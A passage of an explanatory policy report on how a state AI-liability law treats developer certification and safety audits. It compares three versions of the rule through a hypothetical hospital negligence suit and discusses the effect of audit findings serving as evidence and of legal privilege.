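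In response, the bill's author agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The version that an Assembly committee considered in July 2026 contained no such presumption. The committee's amendments added the clause that became law, under which a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive. The final law doesn't provide for certifying models.

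Suppose a criminal used Osprey to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sued Norvane for negligence. Under the first draft, Norvane would win by showing its certificate, unless its misconduct was intentional. Under the presumption, the hospital would have to produce evidence of carelessness, which could be hard because Norvane holds most of the records. Under the final law, Norvane could present an audit done under the state's standards, and the hospital could reply that the audit was out of date or had not covered the safeguard that failed.

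The final rule is the best of the three because it lets courts weigh a certificate according to what the certifier tested. It also leaves Norvane with a reason to act on what it learns after the audit. The Consumer Attorneys of California similarly argued, in opposing the original bill, that courts can already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

Without any protection, however, companies may become less open with auditors. Cooley, a law firm, warns that findings from the Illinois audits may become evidence in lawsuits and enforcement cases. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers confidential. A company that took this advice too far might route its worst safety findings through its lawyers. Legislators could reduce that temptation with a narrow rule that stops plaintiffs from using the repair of a flaw as proof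 of earlier negligence. American courts generally apply this rule to repairs made after an accident. The rule would not protect a company that knew of a flaw and left it open.
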